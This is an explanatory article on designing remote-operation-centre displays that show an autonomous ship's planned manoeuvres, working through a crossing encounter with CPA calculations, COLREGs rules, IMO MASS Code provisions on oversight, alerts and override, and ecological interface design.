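# Designing displays for maritime remote operation centres and showing what an autonomous ship intends

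## What a remote operator supervises

A remote operation centre (ROC) is a place away from a ship, usually on land, from which people supervise the ship or operate some or all of its functions. The ships supervised this way are maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS). The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has a non-mandatory code for them, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which took effect in July 2026. The code defines MASS as ships that can operate independently of human interaction "to a varying degree". For example, one ship may cross open water under software control and need a person only for docking, while another carries a crew and has someone on shore looking after its engines. The operator is the qualified person in the centre who supervises or controls the ship.

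Shipping companies hope that one shore crew can look after several ships, partly because qualified officers are scarce. But Christensen, Tufte and colleagues observed in *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) that most centres still give each vessel its own operator. In July 2026, Krogness reported in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* that the electric vessel Marit, built to cross the Oslofjord without a crew, still had two people aboard while awaiting final approval.

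### Supervising a ship and steering it

*Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) describes four modes of work in a centre, taken from the technical specification ISO/TS 23860. In monitoring, the operator watches the ship, its automation and its surroundings for anything unusual. In tactical control, the operator influences the automation's decisions, for example by changing the route or speed, while the automation keeps handling the ship. In direct control, the operator overrides the automation and handles the ship personally, perhaps in a lock or at an awkward berth. Strategic control covers instructions to a whole fleet, such as a fuel-saving policy.

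People who steer a ship remotely need to know where it is and what surrounds it, but they already know what it will do next because they are about to command it. A supervisor has to find out the ship's "intention", which is the plan its software is about to execute. Unless a display shows that plan, the operator can only infer it from the ship's movements, after the manoeuvre has begun.

The display also has to replace much of the information that an officer on a ship's bridge gets directly. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes the loss of "ship sense", meaning that the operator no longer feels the ship move and cannot look out of the window. Everything the operator knows about the ship comes through a sensor, a data link and an interface.

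### From sensor to rudder

In this example, two ships are under engine power in open water on a clear day. Own ship, the navigator's term for the vessel they are responsible for, is heading due north at 12 knots. The other ship is 4 nautical miles away on a bearing of 045° (north-east, because bearings are counted clockwise from north) and is heading due west at 10 knots. A nautical mile is 1,852 metres, and a knot is one nautical mile per hour.

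Before own ship's rudder moves, the software has to sense the other vessel, track it, assess the risk, choose a manoeuvre and carry it out.

Sensing relies on several instruments with different weaknesses. Radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes, which gives an object's distance and direction, even in darkness and fog, but not its identity. The international regulations for preventing collisions at sea (COLREGs), reprinted in the US ocean agency NOAA's *Navigation Rules* (2026), require navigators to allow for small vessels, ice and floating objects that radar may not detect in time. AIS, the radio system by which ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed, can identify a ship, but only if that ship transmits. An equipment manual's section headed *Not all ships carry AIS* lists leisure craft, fishing boats and warships among the vessels that may have none, and adds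 that a master may switch it off. AIS data can also be poor. In IMO's *Revision of the Revised guidelines for the onboard operational use* (2026), the 27 EU member states, the European Commission and six maritime associations proposed new work to make it more accurate and reliable. Cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, fill some of the gaps. At this step a display could show the camera picture, the raw radar picture and the condition of each sensor.

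In tracking, the software matches detections over time and across sensors, so that a radar echo, a shape in a camera image and an AIS message become one object with one course and speed. The natural place to show this object is the ECDIS, the electronic chart display on which navigators plan and follow a route. IMO's *Electronic Nautical Charts (ENC) and Electronic Chart Display and Information Systems (ECDIS)* explains that, since the IMO revised its equipment rules in 2000, a ship may carry an ECDIS to meet the requirement for nautical charts. A line drawn from the object can show its course and speed. The display could also show which sensors support the track and how old the latest measurement is.

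*Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* (Porathe, 2023) divides navigation into avoiding the ground and avoiding other ships. Many crewed ships already use ECDIS, satellite positioning and an autopilot to avoid the ground, and follow their routes automatically when no other ships are nearby. Officers still avoid other ships manually, and an autonomous ship takes over this task.

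The software assesses risk by predicting how close each tracked ship will come and how soon. The simple collision-avoidance system in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) treats another ship as a threat when the closest approach will occur within a set look-ahead period, the predicted distance is below a set radius, and the ships are getting closer. It then responds to the ship with the highest risk score. An operator could see the predicted distance and time, the limits the designers chose, and which ship triggered the response.

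Some planners simulate a fixed set of courses and speeds and score each for collision risk, breaches of the COLREGs and effort, as Christensen and colleagues explain. The planner in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) instead excludes the velocities that lead to a collision, uses the COLREGs to decide on which side to pass, and takes the remaining velocity closest to the one originally planned. If none remains, it stops the ship. A display could show the new course, the options the planner rejected and the rule it applied.

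Carrying out the plan takes time because a ship is heavy and responds slowly to its rudder. Patil and colleagues therefore limit how much the velocity may change at each step. During the manoeuvre, the operator needs to see how the actual course compares with the commanded one, with an indication of when the ship will return to its route.

An error early in this chain affects every later step. If the sensors miss a small boat, the planner will calculate a manoeuvre that ignores it. The chain also doesn't represent some things. Christensen and colleagues give the example of a flag signalling divers in the water. The usual software works with positions and speeds and does not interpret the flag. An operator who sees both the camera picture and the plan can catch such mistakes, which a display of the plan alone would hide.

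The operator needs what human-factors researchers call situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around the ship, understanding its significance, and projecting what will happen next. In the example, the operator must notice a ship to the north-east, understand which of the two must give way, and foresee how close they will come. A supervisor needs the same awareness of the software, and must know whether it has detected the ship, whether it has classified the encounter correctly, and what it will do.

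### How close and how soon

The closest point of approach (CPA) is the smallest distance that two ships will reach if neither changes course or speed, and TCPA is the time until then. Let x and y be the other ship's position east and north of own ship, in nautical miles. Let u and w be its eastward and northward speed relative to own ship, in knots. Then:

TCPA = −(x·u + y·w) / (u² + w²)

CPA = |x·w − y·u| / √(u² + w²)

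These formulas, written out in components, are from *Expressiveness, Equivalence, and Uncertainty in Velocity Obstacles and Closest Point of Approach* (Dietrich, Imagawa and colleagues, 2026), which calls the distance DCPA, as many engineers do. A negative TCPA means the ships have already passed their closest point.

A distance of 4 nautical miles to the north-east puts the other ship 2.83 miles east and 2.83 miles north. It moves west at 10 knots while own ship moves north at 12, so relative to own ship it moves west at 10 and south at 12. That makes u = −10 and w = −12:

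TCPA = (2.83 × 10 + 2.83 × 12) / (10² + 12²) = 62.2 / 244 = 0.255 hours, or 15.3 minutes

CPA = |2.83 × (−12) − 2.83 × (−10)| / √244 = 5.66 / 15.62 = 0.36 nautical miles

That is about 670 metres, measured between the two ships' tracked positions, not their hulls. Its two decimals also overstate its precision. If the other ship were making 12 knots instead of 10, CPA would be zero, so a two-knot error in the tracked speed could make a collision course look like a near miss.

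The displayed CPA also doesn't show on which side the ships will pass because, as Dietrich and colleagues point out, the ordinary formula gives only a distance. Here own ship would cross about half a mile ahead of the other ship's bow, but the display would also read 0.36 if own ship were going to pass the same distance behind.

### Who gives way

The COLREGs contain no CPA limit. Under Rule 7, navigators must assume a risk of collision if the compass bearing of an approaching ship does not appreciably change, or if they are in doubt. In the example, the bearing moves from 045° to about 047.5° in the first five minutes, which is too small a change to reassure most officers.

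Under Rule 15, when two power-driven vessels are crossing and risk colliding, the one that has the other on its starboard (right-hand) side must keep out of the way and, if circumstances allow, avoid crossing ahead. The other ship is on own ship's starboard bow, so own ship must give way, and Rule 16 requires it to act early and substantially. The other ship, the stand-on vessel, must at first keep its course and speed under Rule 17. It may itself manoeuvre to avoid a collision once it becomes apparent that own ship is not taking the action the rules require.

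These roles exist only while each ship can see the other by eye. In fog, Rule 19 applies instead, and neither ship has the right to stand on. A planner therefore needs data on visibility as well as the geometry of the encounter, and so does anyone checking its plan from a windowless room.

Programmers have to choose numbers for terms such as "early" and "substantial". Porathe, borrowing a description from 1981, likens collision avoidance to a coordination game, in which navigators on different ships must independently choose compatible actions. A manoeuvre that is safe in theory can still fail to coordinate the ships if the officer on the other bridge cannot tell what it is for.

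### Forty degrees to starboard

Suppose that own ship's software plans an immediate turn of 40° to starboard at unchanged speed. Own ship would then move east at 12 × sin 40° = 7.71 knots and north at 12 × cos 40° = 9.19 knots. The relative speeds become u = −10 − 7.71 = −17.71 and w = −9.19:

CPA = |2.83 × (−9.19) − 2.83 × (−17.71)| / √(17.71² + 9.19²) = 24.1 / 19.96 = 1.21 nautical miles

The closest approach now comes after 11.5 minutes, and own ship passes behind the other vessel. The calculation ignores turning time, so a real ship would get somewhat less than 1.21 miles. The same formulas give the result of other actions, with the same simplification:

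| Own ship's action | CPA (nautical miles) | Minutes from now to CPA | Own ship passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep course and speed | 0.36 | 15.3 | ahead |
| Turn 9° to starboard now | 0.00 | 14.3 | collision |
| Turn 20° to starboard now | 0.44 | 13.2 | astern |
| Turn 40° to starboard now | 1.21 | 11.5 | astern |
| Turn 40° to port now | 2.06 | 21.7 | ahead |
| Slow to 6 knots now | 0.97 | 20.0 | astern |
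| Turn 40° to starboard after 5 minutes | 0.70 | 12.9 | astern |
| Turn 40° to starboard after 10 minutes | 0.20 | 14.2 | astern |

In this geometry, a small turn is worse than none, because own ship has to go through the collision course to get from passing ahead to passing behind, and a 9° turn puts it exactly on that course. Under Rule 8, alterations should be large enough to be readily apparent to the other vessel, and a succession of small ones should be avoided. A large turn also takes own ship well past the collision course.

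The port turn has the largest CPA in the table, and an operator who looked only at CPA might prefer it. But it sends own ship across the other's bow, which own ship should avoid under Rule 15. It may also conflict with the other officer's actions. If the officer of the stand-on vessel loses patience and acts under Rule 17, they should not turn to port for a ship on their own port side, so they will probably turn to starboard. For a westbound ship that means turning north, towards the water own ship has just turned into. The main reasons for the starboard turn are the rule and what the other officer will expect, and a display that gave CPA as the only reason would omit them.

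Slowing down is harder to rule out because it keeps own ship on its route and gives a calculated 0.97 miles, although a heavy ship takes time to slow from 12 knots to 6. Under Rule 8, a change of course alone may be the most effective action if there is enough sea room. An operator could reasonably want to know whether the planner evaluated slowing down and why it selected the turn.

### Judging the plan from shore

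The last two rows of the table matter most for a remote centre. After a delay of five minutes, the same turn gives a passing distance of 0.70 miles instead of 1.21. After ten minutes it gives 0.20 miles, or about 370 metres, which is less than if own ship had done nothing.

Delays of that size are realistic. Christensen and colleagues cite experiments on highly automated inland vessels in which taking over control could be expected to take more than 20 seconds, even in simplified scenarios. They also cite a survey on merchant ships that put the time to respond and regain situation awareness on the order of minutes. Porathe writes that whether an operator needs six seconds or six minutes depends on the complexity of the situation and on how far "out of the loop" the person is, meaning how much they have lost track of what the automation is doing. He thinks minutes are more likely for someone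 who has been busy with another vessel.

The working day in a centre may make this worse. Porathe expects that on long ocean passages an operator will oversee several ships and seldom need to intervene, until an alarm calls them to the screen after a long idle period. In one concept in the *Review of Explainable Decision Support*, a single operator looks after up to six ships in quiet waters and inspects each for about ten minutes every hour. Each ship then goes roughly 50 minutes between inspections. The example encounter takes only 15 minutes to go from 4 miles to closest approach, so the operator could miss it entirely. Supervision of this kind depends on alerts, and the developers Krogness interviewed plan for that by normally showing operators only the most critical information and switching the screens to a fuller view when a ship runs into difficulty.

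An operator who may not have thought about this ship for most of an hour gets an alert and a proposed turn. Within a few minutes, the operator has to find the other vessel, recognise that this is a crossing in which own ship must give way, see that the turn leads behind the other vessel, and decide whether to allow the turn. If there were also a small fishing boat without AIS to the north-east, in the water the turn leads into, and the radar had missed it, the planned track on the chart would look exactly the same.

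## What the rules require the displays to do

The MASS Code, which IMO adopted in May 2026, is the main international text on what the remote operator should be able to see and do. It contains no screen layouts or symbols, so a designer has to turn its general provisions into a display and then convince the authorities that the display meets them.

### Legal standing and timetable

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the code as non-mandatory and only "invites" governments to put it into effect. The code covers cargo ships under SOLAS, the main international convention on ship safety, and the centres that operate them. It does not cover passenger ferries, warships or cargo high-speed craft. Even for ships it covers, it applies only where the administration (the flag state's maritime authority) finds existing rules impracticable or insufficient. It applies to individual functions, so a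 fully crewed ship can come under the code if someone ashore navigates it.

IMO plans to adopt a binding version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026). IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) records that several delegations thought this schedule unrealistic and suggested 2036. *IMO MSC 111* (2026), by the classification society DNV, describes 2032 as the earliest date.

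Until then, governments and companies are supposed to report how the code works in practice, during what IMO calls an experience-building phase. The committee deferred a Saudi Arabian proposal on human-automation interaction to this phase, so many of the questions display designers have are still unanswered. In May the working group had no time to discuss how the phase should run. It left that task and a reporting template to the committee's next session, which IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) sets for 14 to 18 December 2026. As of the first week of December, the May text stood unchanged. DNV notes that IMO can adopt the mandatory code without completing the experience-building phase, so binding rules could be adopted before the phase has produced its lessons about displays.

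### What "should" leaves open

Almost every provision in the code uses the word "should". Part II sets out principles for every autonomous or remotely operated ship, including principles on human oversight, transparency and alerts. Part III covers particular functions, such as navigation and remote operation. For each function, it gives a goal and functional requirements, often followed by "expected performances", which are more concrete conditions that a design can meet to satisfy them.

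IMO describes Part II as prescriptive and Part III as goal-based, but the two parts differ less on displays than these labels suggest. Under section 8.7.4, in Part II, operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situation awareness and take responsibility, but the section does not specify how many minutes or what information they need.

The company seeking approval has to fill these gaps together with the flag administration. They agree on evaluation criteria, using the safety expected of a conventional ship as the benchmark. The company also submits a verification and validation plan and a summary of which tasks people do and which software does. IMO wants the administration to be able to use this summary to evaluate the operators' expected workload and cognitive support. A display requirement takes practical effect once it is in these documents.

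A centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates, issued by that ship's flag administration or an organisation acting for it. Two administrations could therefore accept different displays in the same room. Adding a ship can also mean reviewing what was already approved. In the code's example, operators are approved to control one ship, and that approval may need review when the centre takes on a second.

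### Time, information and control

Under section 8.7, operators should be able to understand the system's outputs, supervise the system and verify its decisions as appropriate, and intervene or override it if required. They should always be prepared to take over.

A designer can turn "ample time" into a number. In the crossing example, an immediate 40° turn to starboard gives a CPA of 1.21 nautical miles, and each minute of delay reduces it by about a tenth of a mile:

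CPA ≈ 1.21 − 0.10 × (minutes of delay)

This holds only for that encounter, up to a delay of about 12 minutes, and ignores the time the ship takes to turn. Suppose the company wants the ships to stay at least 1 mile apart, a limit that neither the COLREGs nor the MASS Code sets. The turn then has to start within about two minutes of an alert at 4 miles. If trials show that operators need five minutes to understand the situation and act, the alert has to come about three minutes sooner, when the ships are about 4.8 miles apart.

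Under Section 10.7, the software should give operators "accurate, timely, sufficient and unambiguous information" and let them check the system's behaviour at any time through indicators of task status. For the 40° turn, that suggests a display that distinguishes a turn the planner has proposed from one it has started or completed. Operators should also get feedback after giving a command. On a ship that responds slowly, this means the display should confirm receipt of the order well before the heading changes.

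Under section 9.2, on human-centred design, designers should consider the users, their abilities, their tasks and their workplace throughout a system's life. An assessor cannot verify this from a finished screen and needs records of the design work. Section 9.12.2 adds that operators should take part in validation.

### Does the code require reasons on the screen?

Section 9.13 is a single sentence on keeping the system's operations and decision-making transparent. Section 10.4 applies the words "transparent and explainable" to the software's whole working life and to every decision it makes, but its stated purpose is to give relevant personnel an appropriate understanding of the technology, how its developers built it and how it operates, with methods, data sources and documentation that others can audit. A supplier could argue that a good manual and an audit file satisfy all of this, even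 if the operator's screen shows no explanations.

The navigation chapter comes closer. Under section 16.4.2, the system should analyse the situation, predict how it will develop, and "make the information obtained and all analysis accessible as necessary". The predicted CPA and the classification of the encounter as a crossing surely count as analysis. It is less certain that the reasons for choosing the starboard turn do, because this provision covers situation awareness, while the choice of manoeuvre falls under section 16.4.3, on avoiding collisions and groundings. There, IMO expects the action to be based on a risk assessment but includes no provision for showing that assessment to anyone. The requirement in 16.4.2 is also weak, because information three menus down would still count as "accessible".

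Two other provisions concern presentation. A system that develops the voyage plan should present it "in a form that allows the master to approve the plan" (16.4.1.2). Software for remote operation should present information in a form that operators can understand (18.2.6). Nothing in the code covers how to draw a planned manoeuvre. The code specifies no symbol or colour for the planned track, no minimum look-ahead time and no format for the reasons. A later section compares possible formats for the reasons.

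Section 8.7 therefore gives a designer who wants to display the reasons for the system's decisions a better basis than the sections on transparency do. An operator can hardly verify a decision within two minutes without knowing what it is based on. The data should exist anyway, because section 9.10 says the system's logs should be detailed enough to reconstruct automated decision-making, where it applies. Showing some of that data live is a further step, but the supplier cannot easily object that the system does not produce it.

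### Alerts

Chapter 13 extends to remote centres the bridge alert management principles of an earlier IMO standard, resolution MSC.302(87), which ranks alerts by urgency, from cautions through warnings to alarms and emergency alarms. Under the IMO code, one situation should produce no more than one alert if practicable, and the system should minimise the number of alerts, especially high-priority ones. Each alert should give the operator enough information to understand the consequences and decide what to do. A sound should guide the operator to the station responsible for the function, where the operator can call up the cause and related information.

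In the crossing example, the radar, the tracking software and the planner might each raise an alert about the same ship. A designer following these principles would combine these into one alert that identifies the other ship and shows the time left and the proposed turn.

A station that presents alerts for several ships should be able to sort them by ship and pass the handling of selected ships to another station (13.4.2). Only the station of the operator in charge should offer the buttons to acknowledge or silence an alert. Other stations may show the alert for information, and an action at one station should be visible at the others that need to see it. An abnormal condition that concerns more than one ship should count as an alarm. The failure of a shared satellite link would be one example. The code does not specify what happens to an alert after one operator passes it on and before another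 accepts it. The safe choice is to leave the alert with the first operator until the second has confirmed.

IMO also lists examples of alerts specific to these ships, including losing a backup system and entering a fallback state, which is a predefined state for a ship that can no longer stay within its operational envelope. The list does not include the start of an avoidance manoeuvre. The nearest provision is in section 16.4.4, under which the system should alert the master if circumstances require a deviation from the voyage plan.

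The same section allows the ship to move within predefined limits around its route, so the timing of this alert depends on how the designer interprets the requirement. During the 40° turn, own ship moves away from its northward route at 7.71 knots. With a limit of half a mile on either side, it crosses the limit after nearly four minutes. An alert tied to the ship's position would sound only then, long after the operator could usefully have questioned the turn, whereas an alert tied to the plan would sound as soon as the planner chose a track that crossed the limit. Tying the alert to the plan fits the wording better, because the circumstances make the deviation necessary before it happens.

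The code directs this alert to the master, the one person responsible for the ship at any time, who may be aboard or in the centre. If someone else is supervising the ship, the display should alert that person too. The designer also has to settle with the administration whether an avoidance turn counts as a deviation or a modification of the voyage plan, because under section 16.4.1.1 the master must approve a modification in advance.

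### Override and the control station

Under section 16.5, the means of overriding the navigation system should be simple, immediate, and independent of that system. A button inside the planner's window may not meet the independence requirement, because it could freeze along with the planner. A separate control with its own path to the steering more clearly meets it. The requirement to be immediate applies only to the control, so the operator may still need time to get ready to use it.

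Section 18.2 covers the remote control station. Operators should know the status of the link to the ship, which systems they can control, which location has control, and when conditions fall outside the operational envelope. Only one location should be able to control the ship at a time, and both the centre and the ship should show clearly which one has control.

The envelope is the set of documented conditions and limits for the whole ship, such as wind, visibility or the number of other vessels nearby. Individual systems have narrower limits, which the code calls an operational design domain. Fog may put a camera outside its domain while radar keeps the ship within its envelope, and the code treats this as a degraded state. A single green or red light for the whole ship would hide the difference between a system leaving its domain and the ship leaving its envelope. An envelope indicator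 also would not reveal a small fishing boat that the radar had missed, because the system can only report on conditions it can measure.

When the connection weakens, more important data should go first, in an order that the company fixes in advance (17.2.7). A planned track takes far less capacity than video, so there is a good case for sending the track first, along with the reasons for it. The operator would then still know what the ship was about to do but could no longer use the video to spot what its sensors had missed, and the display should make that obvious.

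### From provision to test

Quoted words in the table come from the code. The right-hand column, including all the numbers, is a designer's inference that a real project would have to justify from its own risk assessment and trials.

| Provision | The code's wording | Designer's inference: a requirement that someone can test |
|---|---|---|
| 8.7.4, time and information | "ample time and sufficient information" | The alert comes early enough for 19 out of 20 trial operators, starting from work on another ship, to act before the last safe moment to turn. |
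| 8.7.1, oversight | "verify system-initiated decisions, as appropriate" | Before the turn starts, operators can state from the screen alone the new course, the ship that caused it, the predicted CPA and the rule the planner applied. |
| 10.7, controllability | "timely indicators of task status" | The display distinguishes proposed, active and completed manoeuvres, and shows a change within 2 seconds of receiving it. |
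| 13.4.2, alerts | "organize alerts per MASS" | With alerts active on three ships, an operator can show those of one ship in a single action, and pass on another ship's alerts without any of them lacking an owner. |
| 16.4.2, access to analysis | "all analysis accessible as necessary" | Selecting a tracked ship opens its CPA, TCPA, encounter type and contributing sensors in one step. |
| 16.4.4, deviation | "alert the master if the prevailing circumstances and conditions necessitate a deviation" | The alert sounds when the planner selects a track outside the route limits, before the ship begins to turn. |
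| 16.5, override | "independent of the systems that they control" | With the planner's software frozen, one action still gives the operator the helm, and the station confirms it. |
| 18.2.4, control station | "know the status of the connectivity" | If testers cut the link, the station shows the loss within 5 seconds and marks every old position and picture with its age. |

The second row goes furthest beyond the text. An administration could cite "as appropriate" to justify accepting a display that shows only the new course. A buyer who also wants the display to show the ship, the CPA and the rule should write them into the contract.

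### What classification societies add

Classification societies inspect ships and set technical rules for them, and a flag administration can authorise a society to issue the code's certificates. Vogler, Sames and colleagues, of DNV, argue that the lack of detailed guidance has held back autonomous ships. Early projects relied on case-by-case assessment and broad guidelines, which led to inconsistent ideas of what was safe and a lot of extra engineering. The argument is plausible given how vague "ample time" is, although DNV has a commercial interest in making it.

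DNV has offered a set of class notations called Autonomous and Remotely Operated Ships (AROS) since January 2025. A notation in a ship's classification shows that the ship meets an additional set of rules. DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping* explains that the AROS rules contain functional and procedural requirements and also cover the remote centre and its connection with the ship. Assessing a display without the link that feeds it would therefore miss part of their scope. DNV (2025) describes the approach as deliberately flexible and expects the rules to mature with the technology, so a designer should check which edition applies to the project.

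The American society ABS published its own requirements in October 2024. ABS explains that these are also goal-based and rely on risk assessment. A designer who follows them will therefore probably still have to write and justify specific display requirements. ABS (2024) stresses that a ship with autonomous functions may still have a crew, and it considers fully autonomous, unmanned vessels case by case.

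The ABS definitions also affect what the operator's screen must include. ABS calls a function autonomous only if systems, not a person, carry out all four stages of the decision loop. A planner that works out the 40° turn and waits for the operator's consent doesn't meet that definition, because a person makes the decision, but a planner that turns unless the operator stops it does meet it. The planner that waits for consent needs a control for approving the turn and a safe default if nobody answers. The planner that turns without consent needs a control for stopping the turn and a clear indication of how long the operator has left to use it.

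## Analysing the work and designing displays from it

Under the MASS Code, operators should have "sufficient information", and a designer needs a way to work out what that is. The obvious way is to list the operator's tasks and display the information each one needs. For the crossing encounter, the tasks are to notice the alert, find the other ship, check who gives way and approve the turn. A display designed this way works as long as events follow the list, but it is little help to an operator who finds that the water to starboard is too shallow for the planned turn, because the list has no task for that.

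Work domain analysis starts from the system instead of the tasks. The analyst describes the ship's purpose, limits and components without assuming that tasks will be done in a particular order. Ecological interface design puts those limits directly on the display, so that the operator can see what is possible without working it out. ("Ecological" refers to the operator's working surroundings, not to protecting the sea.) The human-factors researchers Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente proposed the method in 1989. *Towards a Pluralistic Epistemology* (Man, 2019) explains that they wanted to help operators of complex plants cope with events that the designers had not foreseen.

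### Five levels of description

The main tool is Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy, which describes one system at five levels. The level names below follow Man. The ship entries illustrate what an analyst might write for own ship in the crossing encounter.

| Level | What it describes | For a remotely supervised ship |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Why the system exists | Deliver the cargo safely and on time, within the COLREGs and the operational envelope |
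| Abstract function | The laws and priorities that govern it | Relative motion of ships, momentum, depth of water under the hull, time left to act, who must give way |
| General function | What has to happen, whatever equipment does it | Detect, track, keep clear, steer, propel, exchange data with the shore |
| Physical function | What the equipment can do, and its present state | Radar range, fastest turn at this load, engine power, delay on the data link |
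| Physical form | Where things are and what they look like | Position of each camera, containers that block its view, layout of the operator's desk |

Moving up a level shows why something is done, and moving down shows how. For example, own ship steers to starboard to keep its distance from the other ship, using a rudder that can turn the hull only at a limited rate.

These links are most useful when something goes wrong. Suppose a stack of containers blocks one camera's view to the north-east. The camera still works, so an equipment list would show it in green. But following the links upwards shows that detection in that direction now depends on radar and AIS alone, which makes every calculation of relative motion there less reliable.

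The method came from process plants, where the abstract function level usually describes flows of mass and energy. Van Dam (2014), in *Ecological Approach to Pilot Traffic Awareness*, designed displays for pilots who have to keep clear of other aircraft without a controller's help. He replaced the flows with the physical laws of flight and the geometry of separation. For a ship, this level must also include the collision rules. Unlike physical laws, these are limits that a ship can break, and an analyst trained as an engineer could easily leave them out.

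The analyst first sets the boundary of the system, which for a remote centre includes the data link and the other ships that compete for the operator's attention. After filling in the levels of the hierarchy, the analyst checks whether the operator can currently see each limit and, if not, which measurement would reveal it. Somebody then has to design a way to show the limits, because the analysis doesn't provide one. Van Dam calls this the "creative gap" and says that ecological interface design is not a recipe. His own hierarchy became clearer with every prototype he built and tested. A finished hierarchy is therefore weak evidence of a good display, but an assessor can use it as a checklist, since every limit in it should either appear on a screen or come with a reason for its absence.

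### Bridge equipment in a room ashore

Designers can install proven bridge equipment in the centre without first analysing the work. Man, Weber and colleagues (2018) did roughly that in *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks*, building a supervisory station on top of a complete ship's bridge system and connecting it to simulated unmanned cargo ships. The study was part of MUNIN, an EU project on unmanned shipping.

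Six men took part, and each supervised six ships at once. According to Man's thesis, each participant went through four scenarios of 20 to 30 minutes in random order. The main task was to avoid collisions by finding and identifying traffic on radar and AIS. In side tasks, participants had to decide quickly whether an alarm was false and suggest a remedy if it was not. The researchers recorded performance, asked participants to think aloud, and gave them a questionnaire on situation awareness.

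Man and colleagues found that operators made decisions slowly, were limited in what they could perceive, and showed automation bias, trusting automated output without checking it. Operators also lacked the "ship sense" described earlier. Man adds that an operator absorbed in one alarm could fail to notice a new one from another ship, and suspects that the absence of an audible warning contributed. Man and Lundh had run an earlier trial in the same project with four master mariners and a ship engineer, and found passive monitoring and poor detection of abnormal events (*From desk to field*).

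The individual components were supposedly reliable, but their designers had made them for a bridge, where officers use ship sense to judge what the screens leave out, such as how heavily loaded the ship is. Operators ashore have only the screens. Man and colleagues draw the ecological lesson that designers have to take the new surroundings and their limits into account. In the hierarchy above, that would mean showing how fast the ship can turn at its present load, which an officer aboard partly feels. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* reports from workshops and simulator studies that remote control can start to feel like a game without sensory feedback.

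Six participants are enough to reveal problems like these, but not to estimate how common they are. The study is decent evidence that moving a bridge ashore causes trouble, but it did not compare the bridge equipment with an ecological display, so the case for the proposed solution still rests on argument.

### Values, instructions and limits

Rasmussen also distinguished three levels at which people control a system. Skill-based control is practised and needs little conscious thought, like holding a ship steady on a heading. Rule-based control means recognising a situation and applying a learned response, such as giving way to a ship crossing from starboard. Knowledge-based control is slow and takes the most effort, because no learned response fits and people must reason from how the system works. An example is when two ships approach at once and the correct turn for one leads towards the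 other.

An ecological display should support all three without forcing people to work at a higher level than the task needs. Fay, Roberts and Stanton give a simple example for remotely operated underwater vehicles in *Exploring Ecological Interface Design for Future ROV Capabilities*. A conventional screen displays the remaining fuel as text, and the operator has to work out whether the vehicle can reach its destination. Their alternative draws a circle on the map at the vehicle's expected range, so the operator can see whether the destination is inside it. They had not yet tested this proposal, but it clearly requires less mental work.

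A screen can show the crossing encounter as a list of values, an instruction or an ecological display. A list of values would give a CPA of 0.36 nautical miles in 15.3 minutes, so the operator would know that there is a problem but not how to solve it. An instruction to steer 040° is quicker to follow, but the operator can't tell whether 030° would also work, or how much margin is left if the ship turns slowly. An ecological display would mark all the headings that bring the ships too close, with 040° just outside them. It takes longer to learn than the instruction, but the operator can use it to check the plan as well as follow it.

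### Drawing the solution space

The solution space is the set of courses and speeds that keep own ship clear of other vessels. It excludes every velocity obstacle, which is the set of velocities that would bring own ship too close to another vessel if that vessel held its course and speed.

The derivation is easiest from the other ship's point of view. Draw a circle of 1 nautical mile around it, using the same illustrative passing distance as before. Own ship is 4 miles away, so the circle extends to either side of the line between the ships by

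arcsin(1/4) = 14.48°

The other ship lies on a bearing of 045°. Own ship's motion relative to it must therefore not point anywhere between 30.52° and 59.48°.

To get relative motion, subtract the other ship's velocity from own ship's. If own ship steers heading h at 12 knots, it moves relative to the other ship at 12 sin h + 10 knots to the east and 12 cos h knots to the north. The direction θ of that motion satisfies

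tan θ = (12 sin h + 10) / (12 cos h)

which rearranges to

h = θ − arcsin((10/12) × cos θ)

Putting in the two limits gives the edges of the blocked band:

h = 30.52° − 45.88° = −15.36°, or about 345°

h = 59.48° − 25.04° = 34.44°, or about 034°

If own ship stays at 12 knots, it has to turn about 35° to starboard or about 16° to port. If it keeps its northward heading, it has to change speed instead. On that heading, tan θ = 10 / speed, and the blocked speeds run from 5.9 to 17.0 knots, so the ship could slow to 5.9 knots or, if it is capable of it, speed up to 17.

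Repeating the calculation for other headings fills in the whole space:

| Heading | Blocked speeds (knots) | At 12 knots, own ship |
|---|---|---|
| 340° | 5.2 to 11.2 | clears, passing ahead |
| 000° | 5.9 to 17.0 | comes within 1 mile |
| 020° | 8.0 and above | comes within 1 mile |
| 035° | 12.3 and above | clears, passing astern |
| 040° | 15.2 and above | clears, passing astern |

The row for 020° shows that a 20° turn and a reduction to just under 8 knots together clear the other ship by a mile, though neither is enough alone. This combination would be useful to an operator with shallow water beyond 020°, but it is easy to miss. A display with separate bands for blocked headings and blocked speeds would mark both the turn and the slower speed as unsafe.

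The blocked region also grows as the ships approach. If neither ship changes course or speed for five minutes, the blocked headings run from 337° to 052°. After ten minutes they run from 315° to 106°, and passing astern by a mile requires a turn of well over 90°. An operator watching the band widen can see that time is running out without having to judge urgency from a TCPA.

### Adding the rules

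The port turn needs less than half the change of course and gives the same passing distance. But like the 40° port turn considered earlier, it crosses the other ship's bow, which Rule 15 discourages. A display that showed only the blocked band would make this turn look like the best option.

Showing only the rule is no better. The instruction "Give way, turn to starboard" is correct, but a 20° turn complies with it and still leaves only 0.44 miles between the ships.

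A reasonable design would fill the band from 345° to 034° in a solid colour and hatch the headings to port of it. On a solid heading, the ships come too close whatever anyone intends. A hatched heading should look different because it is physically open and could be the only way out in an emergency, with shallow water to starboard and no time to slow down.

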